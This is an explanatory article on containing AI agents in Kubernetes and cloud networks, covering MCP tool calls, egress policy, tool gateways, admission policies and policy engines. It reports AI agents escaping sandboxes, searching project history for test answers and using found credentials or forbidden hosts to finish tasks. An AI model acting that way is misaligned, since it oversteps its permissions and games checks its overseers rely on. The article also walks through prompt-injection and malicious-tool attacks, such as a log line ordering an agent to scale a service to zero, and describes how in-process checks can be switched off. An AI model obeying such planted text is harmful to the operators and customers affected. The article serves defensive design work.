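# Containing AI Agents in Kubernetes and Cloud Networks: Network Isolation and Application-Level Controls

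## What an agent in a cluster can do, and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tools, calling them and reading the results until it marks the task as done. Operations teams have begun running agents on Kubernetes, an open-source system that places and supervises containers (programs packaged with their own files) across a group of machines called a cluster. Some of these agents manage the cluster itself. Containing an agent means limiting what it can do in the cluster, regardless of what text its model produces. Engineers can do this with network-level controls, which limit the destinations a workload can reach, or with application-level controls, which read each request and allow or block it based on its content.

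### The loop and the tool call

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the loop as an algorithm. The runtime, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, waits for an event such as a message or a scheduled trigger. It assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, stored memory and tool descriptions, adds the request and sends everything to the model. The model returns text, and if the text contains a tool call, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and appends the output to the list of messages. The model receives the longer list on the next pass. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a maximum number of steps.

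The model produces text but never contacts a server itself. A program with credentials and a network connection carries out the actions that the text specifies. Every control on an agent's actions applies at some point between the model's output and its effect.

Many agents make their tool calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. By May 2026 the US National Security Agency considered it the de facto standard for communication between AI services (NSA, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the software into three parts: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. Servers offer tools, such as a log search, a database query or a command that restarts a service. A client can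 request a server's list of tools, which includes each tool's name, description and expected arguments. To use a tool, the client sends its name and arguments. In the revision announced on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each call became a self-contained HTTP request that repeats the tool's name in a header, where machines between the client and the server can read it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require anyone to check a tool call. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call. The NSA quotes MCP's own documentation as saying that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

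Tool results enter the loop in the same stream of text as the user's instructions, a weakness that no version of the protocol removes. As Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post on tool annotations, language models follow instructions they find in content, and they cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. Planting instructions so that an agent follows them as if they came from its user is called prompt injection. The post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. It also cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

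### The cluster and an agent that operates it

A node is one machine in the cluster, physical or virtual. A pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers that share a network address. A namespace is a named division of the cluster to which administrators attach permissions and rules. A deployment is a record of how many copies, or replicas, of a pod should be running.

All changes to these records, including those that restart or rescale a service, are made through requests to the API server. A workload authenticates with a service account token, which Kubernetes by default places in the pod as a file. Any code that can read the file can act under the pod's identity. Role-based access control (RBAC) determines which operations that identity may perform on which kinds of object in which namespace.

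Containers also share their node's kernel, the core of the operating system that handles files, memory and connections. A single vulnerability in it can be enough to get from a container to the node.

An operations agent for a payments service might read the service's logs, restart or rescale its deployments, and write diagnostic scripts that it runs in a code sandbox, a separate pod for untrusted code. It would depend on a model endpoint, the address at which a provider serves the model, and on a package mirror, a server with copies of the software libraries its scripts install. This agent resembles the one in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design study that gives example policies for several of its layers of defence but reports no measurements. The sandboxes in that study normally have no external connections. The example here adds the package mirror, which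 is realistic because a script that needs a library has to get it from somewhere.

This agent has all three parts of Willison's trifecta. The logs may hold customer data. They also hold text that outsiders wrote, because a request to a payments service can leave a line in its log. The agent can send data out through either the model endpoint or the mirror.

### One action, from text to effect

Podala Narasimha describes an attacker who controls a workload in the payments namespace and uses a log line to tell any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. If the model complies, it outputs a call to a scaling tool with three arguments: the production payments namespace, the checkout deployment, and zero replicas.

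The first place to stop this is an in-process check, which runs inside the agent's own process or runtime. In MCP, the host enforces security policies and handles consent, for instance by showing the user a confirmation prompt. The host has a fuller view than any other enforcement point because it holds the whole conversation, so its code could detect that the scaling call came directly after a log read. But the check shares a process with the agent, so whoever takes over that process can switch the check off. Pirch and colleagues found this arrangement to be common in the agents they study, which are extensible assistants modelled on the open-source OpenClaw. In many of them, the model, tools, memory and file access share one trust domain.

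If the call passes, the client sends it to the tool gateway, a separate service that all of the agent's tool calls must go through. The request first leaves the pod and reaches the node and cluster network, where software on the node checks its destination against the pod's rules. Podala Narasimha's example policy lets the agent reach the cluster's name service, the gateway and one model endpoint, but not the API server. Because the gateway is on the list, the network lets the request through, as it would a harmless request for logs.

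The gateway checks the content of each request. It authenticates both the agent and the user behind it, then sends the tool name and arguments to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules. The example rules allow reads within the agent's own namespaces, hold restarts and rescalings in production until a human approves them, and reject requests for zero replicas. The rules have to check the arguments as well as the tool name, because a sensible increase from three replicas to six uses the same tool as a reduction to zero.

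If a misconfigured gateway lets the change through, the tool server behind it, which holds the cluster credentials, passes the change to the API server. RBAC can't block it, because the tool server needs permission to rescale deployments and RBAC has no way to allow scaling while forbidding zero. An admission policy, a rule that the API server applies to the content of each change before accepting it, can forbid scaling to zero. It also works against someone who skips the gateway and calls the API server directly with a stolen token. However, the policy as printed applies only to service accounts in a namespace called "agents". The tool servers in the same design run in another namespace under their own accounts, so an operator who copies the example must extend it to them or it will not check this request. If the API server accepts the change, it records the new number, the nodes stop the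 checkout pods, and customers can no longer pay.

The cloud network consists of the provider's firewalls, routes and private connections around the cluster's machines. It cannot evaluate a rescaling, but it can check traffic that leaves the cluster, including every request to an external model endpoint. It matters more for the agent's scripts, because the gateway receives only one tool call per script, with a block of code as its argument. The code then runs in the sandbox and opens connections without further tool calls. The node's rules check each of those connections, and the cloud network can check the ones that leave the cluster. Some cloud controls also restrict data flows for callers with valid credentials. Google's VPC Service Controls, for example, do this by putting a perimeter around the company's cloud services.

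### Where a control runs and what it can see

These enforcement points differ in where they run and what they can inspect. A control may run inside or outside the agent's compromise domain, which is everything an attacker controls once one component in it is compromised. It may be able to inspect only the destination of a connection, or also the tool's name and arguments. Engineers tend to sort enforcement points into "network" and "application", which conflates these two distinctions.

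A proxy that works only on connections cannot enforce rules about the HTTP requests they carry. In *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026), a Red Hat engineer describes deploying several agents in January 2026 on a cluster where a proxy of this kind on each node checked traffic between pods. When he sent a request from a namespace without permission, the proxy reset the connection before any HTTP exchange took place. But a rule limiting callers to certain HTTP methods had no effect, because enforcing it requires a second kind of proxy that reads HTTP. An operator who never tested such a rule would wrongly believe it was being enforced.

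Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, some checks on tool calls no longer require parsing the request body. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a security team that wants to limit calls to a database tool to ten per customer per minute and block them from one group of machines in one region. Before the revision, a gateway had to parse the body of every request to enforce these rules. Now a header carries the tool's name, and a tool server's developer can mark simple arguments for inclusion in headers too. A general-purpose proxy can filter on these headers if it can decrypt the traffic, since TLS encrypts headers along with the body.

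The payments agent's replica count could be sent in a header this way. A compromised agent might then write three in the header and zero in the body, so the specification requires any server that processes the body to reject a mismatch. That requirement does not cover clients on older versions of the protocol, so the proxy must also refuse requests that do not declare the new version. Otherwise, Körbächer warns, an old client can bypass the policy.

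Place and sight vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Sees destinations | Sees tool names and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's compromise domain | The list of permitted URLs that the agent IronClaw applies to its tools (Pirch and colleagues) | The confirmation prompt in an MCP host (Model Context Protocol) |
| Outside the agent's compromise domain | The egress policy that leaves an agent's pod the name service, the gateway and one model endpoint (Podala Narasimha) | The gateway rule that refuses a request for zero replicas (Podala Narasimha) |

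The upper left cell is the hard one to fill. IronClaw, a security-minded relative of OpenClaw, runs some of its tools in a WebAssembly runtime, a confined environment for small programs, and limits their network requests to a list. Whether the list belongs in this cell depends on what the attacker controls. A malicious tool in the confined environment cannot reach the list, but an attacker who has taken over the agent's runtime can change it like any other setting. The list also does not cover tools that IronClaw calls through an MCP server, because they run outside that environment. Examples are probably scarce because all of a pod's traffic has to cross the node anyway, and a list enforced there covers every program in the pod. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, only NemoClaw, which sandboxes the entire agent, filters network traffic across all channels.

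The API server's admission policy fits the lower right cell only loosely, because it checks the change a tool call produces but has no record of the call itself or the log line that prompted it.

Tool annotations are labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", that a server's author attaches to a tool. A host may use them to decide when to ask for confirmation. An untrustworthy server can mislabel its tools, so annotations belong in none of the cells, though people can mistake them for a control. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing instead to anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft.

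### The failures to contain

Most of these controls are meant to guard against injected instructions. Podala Narasimha makes the worst-case assumption that once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every later tool call and every argument. Under that assumption, a better system prompt makes harm less likely but cannot rule it out.

Tools can also be malicious. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that already used a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent's client to expose the user's messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use, and many systems do not ask for approval again when a server changes. An attacker can also influence the code that an agent writes. A script in the sandbox might look for a service account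 token or attack the shared kernel, and a gateway that approved running the script does not check what the script does next.

An agent may also use forbidden means to do its assigned task, even when no attacker is involved. For example, the payments agent might need a library that the mirror lacks, so its script tries another host, or it might find a password in a log and use it to finish a repair. A filter for injected text would not catch this, because no text was injected. Podala Narasimha's threat model has no separate category for this behavior. The closest is "benign failure", which he uses to mean model error, hallucination and feedback loops. The difference matters for design because an agent that is looking for a way round an obstacle may find a gap that an accident would almost never hit.

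He does list a related abuse by people, in which a user with few permissions asks the agent to do something the user isn't allowed to do. He proposes that tool servers allow only what both the user and the agent have permission to do.

An agent can also cause harm by mistake. In one of Podala Narasimha's cases, an agent keeps restarting a deployment when the real problem is in a downstream database, and each restart makes the incident worse. Every destination is permitted and every argument is acceptable, so checking either one on a single call doesn't catch the mistake. A limit on the number of changes to the same object stops the agent, and the matter then goes to a human. He considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. This is plausible, but he gives no data to support it.

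## The argument for enforcing limits outside the agent's process

Many engineers who run agents refuse to rely on a check that shares a process with the agent. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee how an agent will behave.
2. An agent that runs code can affect whatever shares its process or its user account.
3. A check in that process or account may therefore fail at the moment the operator needs it.
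4. A limit outside the agent's compromise domain still holds after an attacker takes over the agent.

Much of the evidence that agents' behaviour cannot be guaranteed comes from the companies that build them. Meta's guidance for developers, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that Claude models have, without being asked, escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

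NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (AI Red Team, January 2026) notes that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as their user. When an agent shares a developer's account, any script it runs can therefore edit any file the developer can edit. This is dangerous because those files may include the agent's allowlist, which lists the only actions or destinations it is permitted to use.

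Code that the agent did not write can do the same. Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) discusses the March compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. The malicious package stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and Kubernetes configuration files. An agent that imports a compromised library runs the attacker's code in the same process as its own checks.

If a check runs in the agent's process, the two can also fail together. Suppose an attacker takes over the agent in one session out of 100, and the check misses one harmful action in 100. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through in about one session in 10,000. If taking over the agent also lets the attacker switch off the check, harm gets through in one session in 100, the same rate as with no check.

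A check can also run too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran in Claude Code, its coding agent, before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct one, the program read a project's settings at startup and ran a command from them before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by postponing that work until after the trust prompt.

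The best available evidence that outside limits still hold is an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that hid a request to send out cloud credentials among routine setup steps. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defenses are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach. It does not report repeating the exercise with those limits in place.

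### Complete mediation and the confused deputy

The argument is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which matter most here. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job allows.

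An in-process check on tool calls does not provide complete mediation once the agent can run code, because a script can open a file or a connection without making another tool call. Podala Narasimha restates the principle for agents as a requirement that every action leave the agent's process through the gateway or the Kubernetes API server, which authenticates it, authorises its arguments and logs it. If an attacker still gains control of the agent, least privilege limits the damage to what the agent's permissions allow.

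Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An agent that reads customer data poses the same problem. Their "protected subsystem" is a set of procedures and data in its own domain that other programs can call only at designated entry points, and it resembles a tool gateway.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a different failure that moving a check does not prevent. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory,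 and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, but no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorise access to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have had to supply a ticket for that file, which the user did not have.

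An agent with a broad service account is a confused deputy whenever it acts on a request from someone with fewer permissions. A tool server that holds the cluster's credentials has the same problem, even though it runs outside the agent's process. Podala Narasimha proposes that the gateway exchange the user's token for a narrower one that names the user and the agent, so that the tool server can check both. An engineer therefore has to decide whose permissions to check as well as where to run the check.

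### Who makes the argument

Podala Narasimha takes this argument furthest, requiring every control to work even if an attacker fully controls the agent. His first design principle is that "the model is not a security boundary". He lists ten classes of threat and assigns each at least one primary control outside the agent's process. He based the assignments on his own judgment and proposes experiments to test them, such as disabling the layers above each enforcement point to see whether that point prevents the harm on its own.

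NVIDIA's team bases its advice on its experience of attacking such systems. It makes three controls mandatory:

- blocking egress (network traffic leaving a workload) except to known-good destinations
- blocking file writes outside the agent's workspace
- blocking all writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are

Egress control comes first because an attacker with an open connection can copy out secrets or operate the machine remotely. NVIDIA also advises limiting DNS lookups to designated servers, since a lookup can carry data out. The ban on writing to configuration files is stricter than the others because it applies even when the user approves the change. These files can define commands that run outside the sandbox, so an agent that edits them can escape it.

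The team wants the operating system to enforce these rules. An application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but once the application has started another program, it cannot see or control what that program does. Attackers exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one. A rule in the operating system applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA considers lists of forbidden commands largely redundant where such rules exist, but still useful if someone has misconfigured the sandbox.

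Traefik, which sells gateways for APIs, models and tools, has a commercial interest in arguing that limits should be enforced outside the agent's process. It compares agents with ordinary infrastructure, where a firewall does not run inside the application it protects, and calls controls that depend on the runtime's integrity "assumptions". It asks operators which controls would still work if a poisoned file entered the agent's context, a useful question whatever they buy.

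### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If nobody can reliably stop injected instructions from reaching a model, defenders can still make those instructions less useful to an attacker. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that the only safe course is to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. That rate is too low in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

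An operator can in principle remove any of the three capabilities, but the payments agent needs its logs, and reading them gives it two of the three. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. When researchers reported data theft from assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, vendors mostly responded by closing the channel the data had left through. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a setting that reached individual accounts in June 2026, takes the same approach by limiting outbound requests. OpenAI says it does not stop injected text from affecting an answer. Willison welcomed the setting because its mechanisms are deterministic and do not rely on another model's judgment.

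Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

The *Agents Rule of Two* requires human approval for a task that needs all three. Meta presents the rule as a measure to use until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

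Property C is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta. Blocking egress can stop data theft, but it removes only half of C, because an agent with no outside connection can still ask the tool gateway to scale the checkout service to zero. The rule also permits A and C together, which can still cause harm. An agent that reads strangers' bug reports and can edit a public documentation site can publish an attacker's text without access to private data.

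Podala Narasimha matches each part of the combination to a Kubernetes control. Tool authorisation limits what content the agent reads, RBAC and the placement of secrets limit its access to sensitive resources, and egress policy limits its communication. Only egress policy is a network control, and it rarely blocks communication completely because the agent still has to reach its model.

### How hard a limit is to get around

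Limits outside the agent's process range from a proxy on the same machine to having no network card. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project released in March 2026, rates the strength of agent-isolation products from 0 to 4 on each of seven layers, including the network, credentials and the actions an agent may take. The table applies the full definitions, from SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, to the network layer.

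| Score | Level | Who can get around or undo the limit | Network example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no limit | Open access |
| 1 | Cooperative | The agent's own code can ignore it | Settings that ask programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software-enforced | An operator can reconfigure it, but code in the sandbox cannot avoid it | A proxy that receives all traffic by redirection |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | Nobody can weaken it during the session | A filter in the kernel |
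| 4 | Structural | Nobody, because the resource does not exist in the sandbox | No network interface |

The difference between a score of 1 and a score of 2 matters most for agents. If a script can open a connection without using the proxy, the score stays at 1, no matter how well the proxy inspects traffic.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how fine the control is, and it is often lower for stronger controls. Removing the network interface gets 4 for strength but only 1 for fineness, since the network is either on or off. A kernel filter that matches addresses and ports gets 3 for strength and 2 for fineness, while a policy engine that evaluates the content of an action gets 2 for strength and 3 for fineness. Some designs do well on both. For example, a proxy that decrypts and reads requests scores 3 on each when the kernel sends it all the traffic.

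The taxonomy scores kernel packet filters at 3, but in a Kubernetes cluster they fit the definition of 2 better, because anyone with permission to edit a network policy can loosen the rules while the pod is running. An operations agent with that permission could loosen the rules on its own pod.

A score also describes only how a control is arranged, so the software may still have flaws. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the development-environment vendor Coder, gives a 2 to the network boundary that OpenAI's agents broke through in July 2026. That boundary relied on a single proxy, which had a vulnerability. The piece leaves several other layers unscored because the public accounts did not describe them.

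The project had scored 26 products at launch, and its author labels the first version as pending community review. According to the TechRadar piece, nearly all the entries are based on documentation, with little hands-on testing. The scores still show uneven protection. E2B, which runs agents' code in microVMs (small virtual machines with their own kernels), gets 4 for isolation from the host but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read its secrets freely. The author calls the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and exposed credentials "a false sense of security".

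### If models become robust enough

There is better evidence than a year ago against the premise that nobody can guarantee an agent's behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether to allow each command, the default in most Claude Code plans. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models.

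When the results came out, Willison said he would love to believe them but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any such check could recognise a malicious package if installing it looked like an ordinary part of running a project's tests.

Even when none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 0.4% for 720 attempts. But repeated attempts at the same scenario are not fully independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives a ceiling of about 4%.

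Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can easily make many attempts. In an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of injection attacks succeeded with a single attempt, but 5–6% succeeded when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. Anyone who can send requests to the payments service can make 100 attempts by writing 100 lines to its log.

Injection is also only one way an agent can go wrong. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89%. This is a strong argument for replacing routine human approval with an automated check, but limits outside the agent's process would still have to stop the remaining 11%. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

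Anthropic continues to invest in containment because risk depends on both the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models reduce the likelihood, while wider access increases the damage. Podala Narasimha adds that limits outside the model still apply when a team replaces one model with another. The objection is reasonable for agents with little access. If the worst an agent can do is give a bad summary of public documents, a robust model may be enough protection. But an agent that can stop a payments service needs a limit that does not depend on the model's success rate.

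### Agents that cannot run code

An attacker who injects text into an agent can control what the model writes without controlling the agent's process. If the agent has three fixed tools and none can run code or write files, the attacker can choose which tools the model calls and with what arguments, but cannot rewrite the function that checks those arguments. Traefik's warning that a prompt injection can override controls in the agent's process is too broad for such an agent.

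The taxonomy gives the network layer a score of 2 if an agent's code runs in an interpreter that offers no direct network access, only a function that checks each request. A separate proxy with redirected traffic gets the same score. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, similarly has a model propose actions and a deterministic policy engine decide whether to carry them out. The engine has to be outside the model, but the design doesn't require a separate machine. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security vendor Sophos, reports that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists and that no mainstream coding agent has adopted it.

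The premise about shared processes therefore applies only where an attacker can get code to run, which is narrower than its supporters sometimes claim. An attacker can do this without a tool labelled "run code". A compromised library can run code without a tool call, and a tool that writes files can change a configuration that starts a program. The interpreter may also have a memory bug, which, according to the taxonomy, can compromise the host because the interpreter runs inside the host's process.

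An in-process check can provide real protection against injected text for a small agent with fixed tools and few dependencies. The operations agent in the payments example writes and runs diagnostic scripts, so this exception does not apply if those scripts run in the agent's own process or under its own account.

### What a platform hook knows

A hook is a point where an agent platform pauses before an action and requests a decision from a policy service. In *Webhook vs Egress* (2026), Waldrep compares hooks with egress firewalls, which inspect an agent's outbound traffic. He has a stake in the comparison because he runs an egress firewall called Pipelock, but he gives hooks considerable credit.

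A hook can link an action to the user who requested it, the prompt that led to it and the agent's normal behaviour, so it can refuse a privileged action that a low-privilege user started. A firewall inspects traffic and cannot detect whether a service account is impersonating someone. It also cannot monitor an agent that works entirely inside a hosted product, such as one that reads and changes records within Salesforce.

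A hook works only if something calls it. A managed platform can enforce its own hook for actions that stay on the platform, but a custom agent or an automated build job may never contact the policy service, and an injected instruction can steer an agent towards a tool without a hook. If the check times out, some platforms fail closed and stop the action, while others fail open and let it proceed.

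A firewall works only if the agent has no other route to the network. Waldrep concludes that most serious deployments end up with both hooks and a firewall. He suggests choosing which to start with based on where the agent's traffic goes. In his view, hooks cover most of the risk if everything runs on managed platforms, while teams with custom tools should start with egress control.

The objection is right that context is valuable, but the reliability of that context depends on who supplies it. A signed token can prove a user's identity to a gateway outside the agent's process. But the agent's explanation of why it wants to restart a service comes from the agent itself, so a compromised agent can send a false one. A policy service can use that explanation to catch honest mistakes, but should not grant extra permission because of it.

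### Gateways and network rules

The four steps require an enforcement point that the agent's code cannot alter, but they don't require it to be a network control. A tool gateway in its own pod with its own identity qualifies, as does the admission policy at the API server. Two of NVIDIA's three mandatory controls concern files, and Traefik recommends gateways that read content. The argument doesn't show that network rules are better than application-level checks, because it addresses where a control runs and not how much it should inspect.

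Placing a control outside the agent's process does not make it correct. Anthropic describes a case in which files left a sandbox through the company's own API, which the egress rules had to allow. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session token of the agent's virtual machine. It put the proxy inside that machine because its servers could not distinguish these requests from any other customer's. A check may need information that exists only close to the agent, and the designer then has to protect a control in a more exposed place.

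Network rules have the advantage of covering connections that a script opens by itself and preventing agents from bypassing the gateway. If an agent has another route to the API server, the gateway restricts it only when it chooses to go through the gateway, however good the gateway's rules are. Podala Narasimha's egress policy closes that route.

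## Application-level controls and the meaning of an action

Network rules can force the payments agent to send every tool call through the gateway, but they cannot filter calls by what they would do. Engineers have several kinds of checks for that, some based on a model's judgment and others on written rules. Only some of these checks run where a compromised agent cannot switch them off.

| Control | What it works from | What decides | Where it runs |
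|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | The agent's own model | The agent's context |
| Classifier on incoming text | Tool results, before the agent's model reads them | A separate model | Often the model provider's servers |
| In-process permission check | Tool name and arguments | Fixed rules | The agent's runtime |
| Human approval | The action as the software displays it | A person | The agent's application, or the gateway |
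| Review by a second model | The proposed action and what the user asked for | Another language model | A separate model call, which the agent's runtime starts |
| Tool gateway | Caller's identity, tool name and arguments | Written policy | A separate service |
| Admission policy | Requester's identity and the changed Kubernetes object | Written policy | The API server |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code combines several of these controls. A classifier scans tool results before they reach the agent's model. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the classifier passes it on with a warning, which, like a system prompt, influences the model but doesn't block anything. When the model proposes an action, fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo. A second model reviews most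 other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

AWS argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that hard-coded checks are more robust than system prompts, which prompt injection can override. But checks scattered across many tools are hard to audit, so AWS recommends a single checkpoint outside both the agent and its tools. AWS sells such a checkpoint, but the design does let a security team read and change all the rules in one place without editing the agent.

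### A tool gateway's decision

Suppose the payments agent asks to set the checkout deployment to three replicas. In Podala Narasimha's design, the call goes through these steps:

1. The gateway authenticates the agent by its workload identity, a credential tied to the pod's service account, and the user by a token.
2. It sends a policy engine the identities of the agent and the user, the tool name, the arguments and details of the session.
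3. The engine evaluates its rules and answers allow, deny, or allow once a human approves.
4. If the call needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows an engineer who asked for it, the stated reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change.
5. The gateway forwards the call to the tool server if the answer is yes, and otherwise refuses it.
6. It logs the call and the decision under an identifier that links them to the API server's own audit record.

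The example policy is written for Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine with its own rule language, Rego. The policy denies requests by default. One group of rules lists reasons for refusal, such as a scaling call with zero replicas or a namespace outside the agent's assigned ones. Another group grants permission only if none of those reasons applies. None applies to a call to scale to three replicas in production, but the policy classes scaling as disruptive, so the engine allows the call subject to approval. A call to scale to zero replicas matches a reason for refusal, so the engine denies it by default without an engineer having to review it.

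The printed rules are stricter than the design's table of permissions. The table lets the agent act freely in development, but the only rule that permits scaling applies to production namespaces, so the engine blocks all scaling in development. This error is safer than being too permissive, but it would stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

An approval covers only one call, and it expires. The gateway ties it to a hash of the tool name and arguments, a short fingerprint that changes if any of that text changes, so an agent cannot get approval to scale to three replicas and then use it to scale to zero.

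The other engine Podala Narasimha suggests is Cedar, a policy language from AWS. AWS released a Cedar policy engine that attaches to its own tool gateway on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Cedar also denies by default, and a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule, regardless of their order. If the policy would refuse a tool in every case, the gateway omits that tool from the list it gives the agent.

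One of AWS's example policies permits bulk discounts only for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model cannot alter. The quantity comes from the model's tool call, so the policy can limit it but cannot confirm that the customer wanted that many.

Because Cedar has no loops or stored state, AWS can translate policies into formulas and check them automatically. The checks can detect that a rule requiring a customer to be both Gold and Platinum can never apply. They can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, an author adds a condition to an exception, which looks stricter but permits more orders. These checks are particularly important because AWS lets authors describe a policy in ordinary English and has a language model write the Cedar.

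Gateway rules also depend on a reliable identity. *Agents, MCP, and Kubernetes, Part 5* (Ramhit and Khvastunov) describes a code-review system in which several agents share a gateway and only one of them may use the GitHub tools. The printed rule identifies the caller from a header that each agent adds to its own requests, so a compromised agent could put another agent's name there. The cluster network authenticates every workload, but the rule doesn't compare that identity with the header. Basing the rule on the authenticated identity would be safer.

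### Pinned tool descriptions

An agent's model uses tool descriptions to choose which tool to call, so a hidden instruction in a description can redirect it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway records a hash of each tool's description and argument list when the operator approves the tool. If the server later presents different text, the gateway rejects or quarantines the server. This check would have caught the malicious server in the NSA's WhatsApp example, where the server replaced a harmless description after installation. The gateway also blocks registration of any tool whose name is easily confused with that of another server's tool.

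In one of his worked cases, the operator approved an outside company's server months ago. The server then changes a description to include instructions for the agent to read a secret and pass it as an argument to the server's own tool. The hash no longer matches, so the gateway quarantines the server. Even if the gateway failed to do so, the agent would have no secret to pass on, because no tool returns secrets and RBAC does not let the agent read them.

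Pinning detects only changes to the description. It doesn't help if the description was already malicious when the operator approved it, or if the server keeps the same description but changes the code behind it or returns malicious results. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so someone has to review each one. MCP has no standard for signed and versioned descriptions. Podala Narasimha lists this among the gaps that make such controls hard to move between gateways.

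### Three replicas or none

The payments agent might make two calls, one to scale checkout to three replicas and one to scale it to zero. Both go from the same pod to the same gateway address, on port 8080 in Podala Narasimha's egress policy. Behind the gateway, the tool server sends both to the same API server. They differ only in one number inside the request, so a rule that filters by destination must allow both or block both.

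RBAC cannot separate them either. RBAC Atlas' *Update Deployment Scale (Resource Abuse/DoS)* rates permission to change a deployment's scale as high risk because anyone with it can set the replica count very high or very low.

The gateway's rule refuses the second call because it checks the argument. The admission policy, a Kubernetes ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, can also refuse the call at the API server. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lists the feature as stable since version 1.30. The policy's rules use the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions.

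Podala Narasimha's policy applies only to specified objects and operations, and only to requests from agents' service accounts. Its three rules forbid agents to change anything in the control-plane namespaces or their own namespaces, to delete workloads, or to scale workloads to zero. A request to scale checkout to three replicas satisfies all three rules, but a request to scale it to zero is meant to fail the last one, in which case the API server refuses the change and records the attempt.

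The policy still applies to a caller who bypasses the gateway, because the API server makes the change itself. A caller can't rescale a deployment without passing the API server's checks, short of breaking into the cluster's database. The gateway's rule is still useful because the gateway can consider the user and the session and can hold a call for approval, while the API server can only accept or reject it. For this reason, Podala Narasimha deliberately puts the rule in both places.

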